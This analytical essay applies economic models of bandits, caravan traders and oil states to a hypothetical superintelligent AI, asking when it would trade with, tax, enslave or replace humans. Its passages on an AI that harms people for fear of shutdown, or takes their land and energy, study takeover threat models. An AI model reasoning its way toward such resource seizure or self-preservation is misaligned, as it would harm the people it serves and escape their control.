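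Olson's model of the settled bandit may also describe real dictators badly. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Olson treats such rulers almost as profit-maximizers, and gave Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. An AI that wanted only zinc might fit the model better than Stalin or Mao did. But an AI that feared that people might switch it off could have reasons to harm them even when this reduced its income.

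Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would invest more. Olson explains that subjects tend to doubt such promises because no court can enforce them against a ruler who can overrule every court. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. People who doubted the AI's promise would invest less, so it would have less to lose by robbing them.

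### Traders and bandits in west central Africa

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AIs have uncertain claims to it. Such an AI has no reason to leave anything for next year. For this case, Thompson relies on *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which the economist Peter Leeson examined trade in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. His evidence came from reports by about 20 European travelers.

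Caravans carried cloth, alcohol, tobacco and guns inland and brought back ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The traders controlled the supply of firearms, most villages had no defenses, and a caravan could rob a village and leave before anybody organized a pursuit. Refusing to deal with violent traders would not have kept them away. Leeson points out that a boycott can work when only the weaker side is mobile, but here the traders were the mobile side. An AI that could copy itself to other computers would be mobile like the caravans, and most people would find it much harder to move.

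The villagers protected themselves by keeping little that was worth stealing. They left much of the rubber and wax in the forest until a trader had paid for it, and elephant hunters took payment for tusks before obtaining them. Traders waited months or even years for delivery. They couldn't easily take back the advance, because villagers soon used up the alcohol, tobacco and cloth. A trader waiting for goods also had a reason to keep his debtors alive and protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior were supplying nearly $4 million worth of Angola's exports a year.

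Credit gave much less protection to villages whose wealth was slaves and livestock, which they couldn't leave uncollected in a forest. Reports from the first half of the century, when slaves were more important to the trade, rarely mention credit agreements. When one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader seized ten men and ten goats. Vulnerable villages also demanded tribute from visiting caravans. Leeson interprets this as a charge on peaceful traders that helped cover the damage done by violent ones.

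In Thompson's version, people produce only enough zinc for their own use unless the AI pays in advance. They don't need to agree on this, because nobody wants to produce a surplus for an AI to steal. The AI does best by stealing a large stock of zinc. Its next best options, in order, are trading, ignoring people, and stealing the little they keep for themselves. If people hold no large stock, it must either pay in advance or ignore them. Suppose that trading is worth 50 to the AI and that it could earn 40 by doing something else. It will pay in advance if zinc delivered later is worth at least 80% as much to it as zinc delivered now (40 ÷ 50). Otherwise it will ignore people, and they will live at subsistence.

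Thompson's own payoffs don't quite support his claim that people fare worse in each successive case. If the AI pays in advance, people get their best possible outcome, the same as when a government enforces trade. They do worse than under taxation only if the AI is too impatient to wait for delivery. Credit can therefore restrain an AI with no lasting interest in people, provided it is patient enough to wait.

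Withholding also works only if the AI cannot force people to work. The caravans kept moving and could hardly supervise rubber gatherers for months, but a superintelligence could stay and supervise people. Thompson treats slavery as another form of the settled bandit's rule, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough. His reassuring result therefore rules out complete plunder but not slavery.

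He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is too shortsighted to care about future output.

### An AI that can replace human production

This assumes that the AI wants what people produce. Suppose it could use the same land and energy to produce 200 a year with its own machines. The table compares the total value of each of its choices, first if replacing people costs nothing and then if it has to spend 1,000 on new machines.

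| Next year's gain counts for | Rob people once | Tax people every year | Replace people, no cost | Replace people, cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 80 | 400 | −600 |
| 75% | 100 | 160 | 800 | −200 |
| 95% | 100 | 800 | 4,000 | 3,000 |

If replacing people is free, it is worth five times as much to the AI as taxing them, however patient the AI is. If replacing them costs 1,000, an impatient AI robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and one that values a gain next year at more than 84% of the same gain this year replaces them. The patience that makes Thompson's AI a tolerable ruler would therefore give this AI a stronger reason to take the land.

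Thompson comes closest to addressing this problem in a footnote about comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better than people at making zinc might leave the mining to them because its attention was more valuable elsewhere, such as in space engineering. That is a good reason not to spend an AI's attention on routine work, but people also occupy land and use energy. In the example, replacing them gains the AI 160 a year. Comparative advantage would save them only if running the machines that replaced them took attention worth more than 160 a year elsewhere. That is unlikely if building more computers to supervise the mines would take few resources.

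In his conclusion, Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people have but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would try harder if the harm were greater. But a bribe would work only if the AI wanted something people could offer, and an AI that needs no human inputs might not. He doesn't model an AI that has no use for people's work but does want their land and energy.

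Many people who fear superintelligence have that kind of AI in mind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes their argument that most goals an AI might have would require a lot of energy and computing equipment, so the AI would eventually divert resources from human use.

Replacement also makes Thompson's three conditions less independent than they seem. A rival AI would have little reason to welcome refugees whose work it didn't need. An AI that made its own zinc would lose nothing if people stopped making theirs, however much it cared about the future. Escape, taxation and withholding could all stop protecting people at about the same time. People would still be safe if they could punish the AI, or if a powerful rival cared about them for reasons other than their work.

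Olson's comparison suggests the same limit. A rancher protects his cattle because they earn him money, and if he can earn more by planting wheat, he has no reason to keep the herd. Olson also observed that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to conquer another tribe or keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to be worth guarding. This protected people from slavery, but it would not have protected them from someone who wanted their hunting grounds.

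### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from sources that require little of their citizens' labor. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025, uses them as a model for a world with AI. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A government that relies on income taxes gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, but one that relies on oil can do without their taxes. According to the essays, states and companies that earn their money from AI will similarly lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people.

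An earlier example than oil is guano, bird droppings used as fertilizer, which Peru exported in huge quantities in the nineteenth century. The sociologist Miguel Centeno, quoted in a discussion of the essays, argued that this income let the Peruvian state survive with hardly any contact with its own society. The state abolished other taxes and did not need to build an efficient administration. AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people further than guano or oil did, because it might also do the work of armies, police forces and courts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers how AI might replace citizens in those roles as well as in paying taxes.

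In this comparison the strong party is a government or company that owns AI, whereas in Thompson's it is the AI itself. One reader of the essays thought this difference was important, arguing that an AI able to do every job would already be dangerous in its own right. But in both cases, whoever controls the machines has less economic reason to look after people if their work adds nothing.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explains that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and power partly to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and stopped production. They also had a strong interest in public education and health care because they needed capable workers. AI could remove that need and make unrest easier to suppress. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments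 in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology reduced unrest.

Feudal lords specialized in violence and couldn't grow their own food, so even they depended on their peasants. Carvalho contrasts them with an imaginary family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars to pay for its food, cooks and cleaners, and the government taxes these transactions. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make machines that farmed its land and cleaned its house. It would then buy and sell much less, and the government would have little to tax.

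Carvalho presents this future as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. It could happen without a monopoly, because a hundred competing owners who needed no workers would have as little economic reason to support people as a single owner would. Competition protects people in Thompson's model because the competitors want what those people produce.

But not all oil states neglect their citizens. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Autocrats ruled both countries throughout. Yet deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use,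 includes Oman among countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to politics. Rulers who face a serious threat of revolt may spend oil money on welfare to keep the population content, as Oman's did. This is encouraging, because it shows that people can benefit from wealth they did little to produce. But the Omanis' protection depended partly on their ability to threaten the ruler, an ability that Carvalho expects AI to weaken.

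Norway's citizens also benefit from oil, but the country was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found any. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, whom the essays also quote, expected states that depend on the same export to develop similar weaknesses unless they had built strong institutions beforehand. Norway fits her exception. The same reader doubted that comparing Norway with the Congo could prove much, since they differ in so many other ways. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are more alike, but a comparison of two countries is still weak evidence for a general rule.

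### When the settled bandit becomes an oil state

Which of the two comparisons fits depends mainly on whether people's work is worth more to the strong than the best other use of the land, energy and other resources that people need. Olson's warlord had no alternative to his peasants, so he gained by protecting them. The ruler of an oil state can sell oil whether or not most citizens work. In the table, the strong gain by keeping people who yield 40 if machines on the same land would yield 30, but not if the machines would yield 200.

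AI could move the world from one situation to the other, possibly suddenly. If machines could do only 99% of the work, the remaining human tasks would be weak links in the economy. The people doing them would have a lot of bargaining power, and Thompson's argument for restraint would be at its strongest. Once machines could do those tasks too, most of that power would disappear. So if the strong had treated people well because they needed them, even a long period of good treatment would be poor evidence about what came next.

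Promises made during that period would help only if something still enforced them afterwards. *Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to do so, and Norway shows why timing might matter. Citizens who still pay most of the taxes and staff the army can insist on rules about who will benefit from AI later. If those rules gave citizens a lasting ability to punish violations, they might keep their share even after their work lost its value.

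Supporting people might also become very cheap. If the AI in the table earned a million a year from everything else, leaving people their land would cost it 160, or 0.016% of its income. Even a slight concern for them might outweigh that cost. Thompson's AI has no such concern, so it would take the land unless people or their allies could make taking it unprofitable.

Government budgets might give an early warning that governments are starting to depend on AI much as oil states depend on oil. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. The warning sign would be taxes on AI companies rising toward the Saudi level while taxes on wages shrank.
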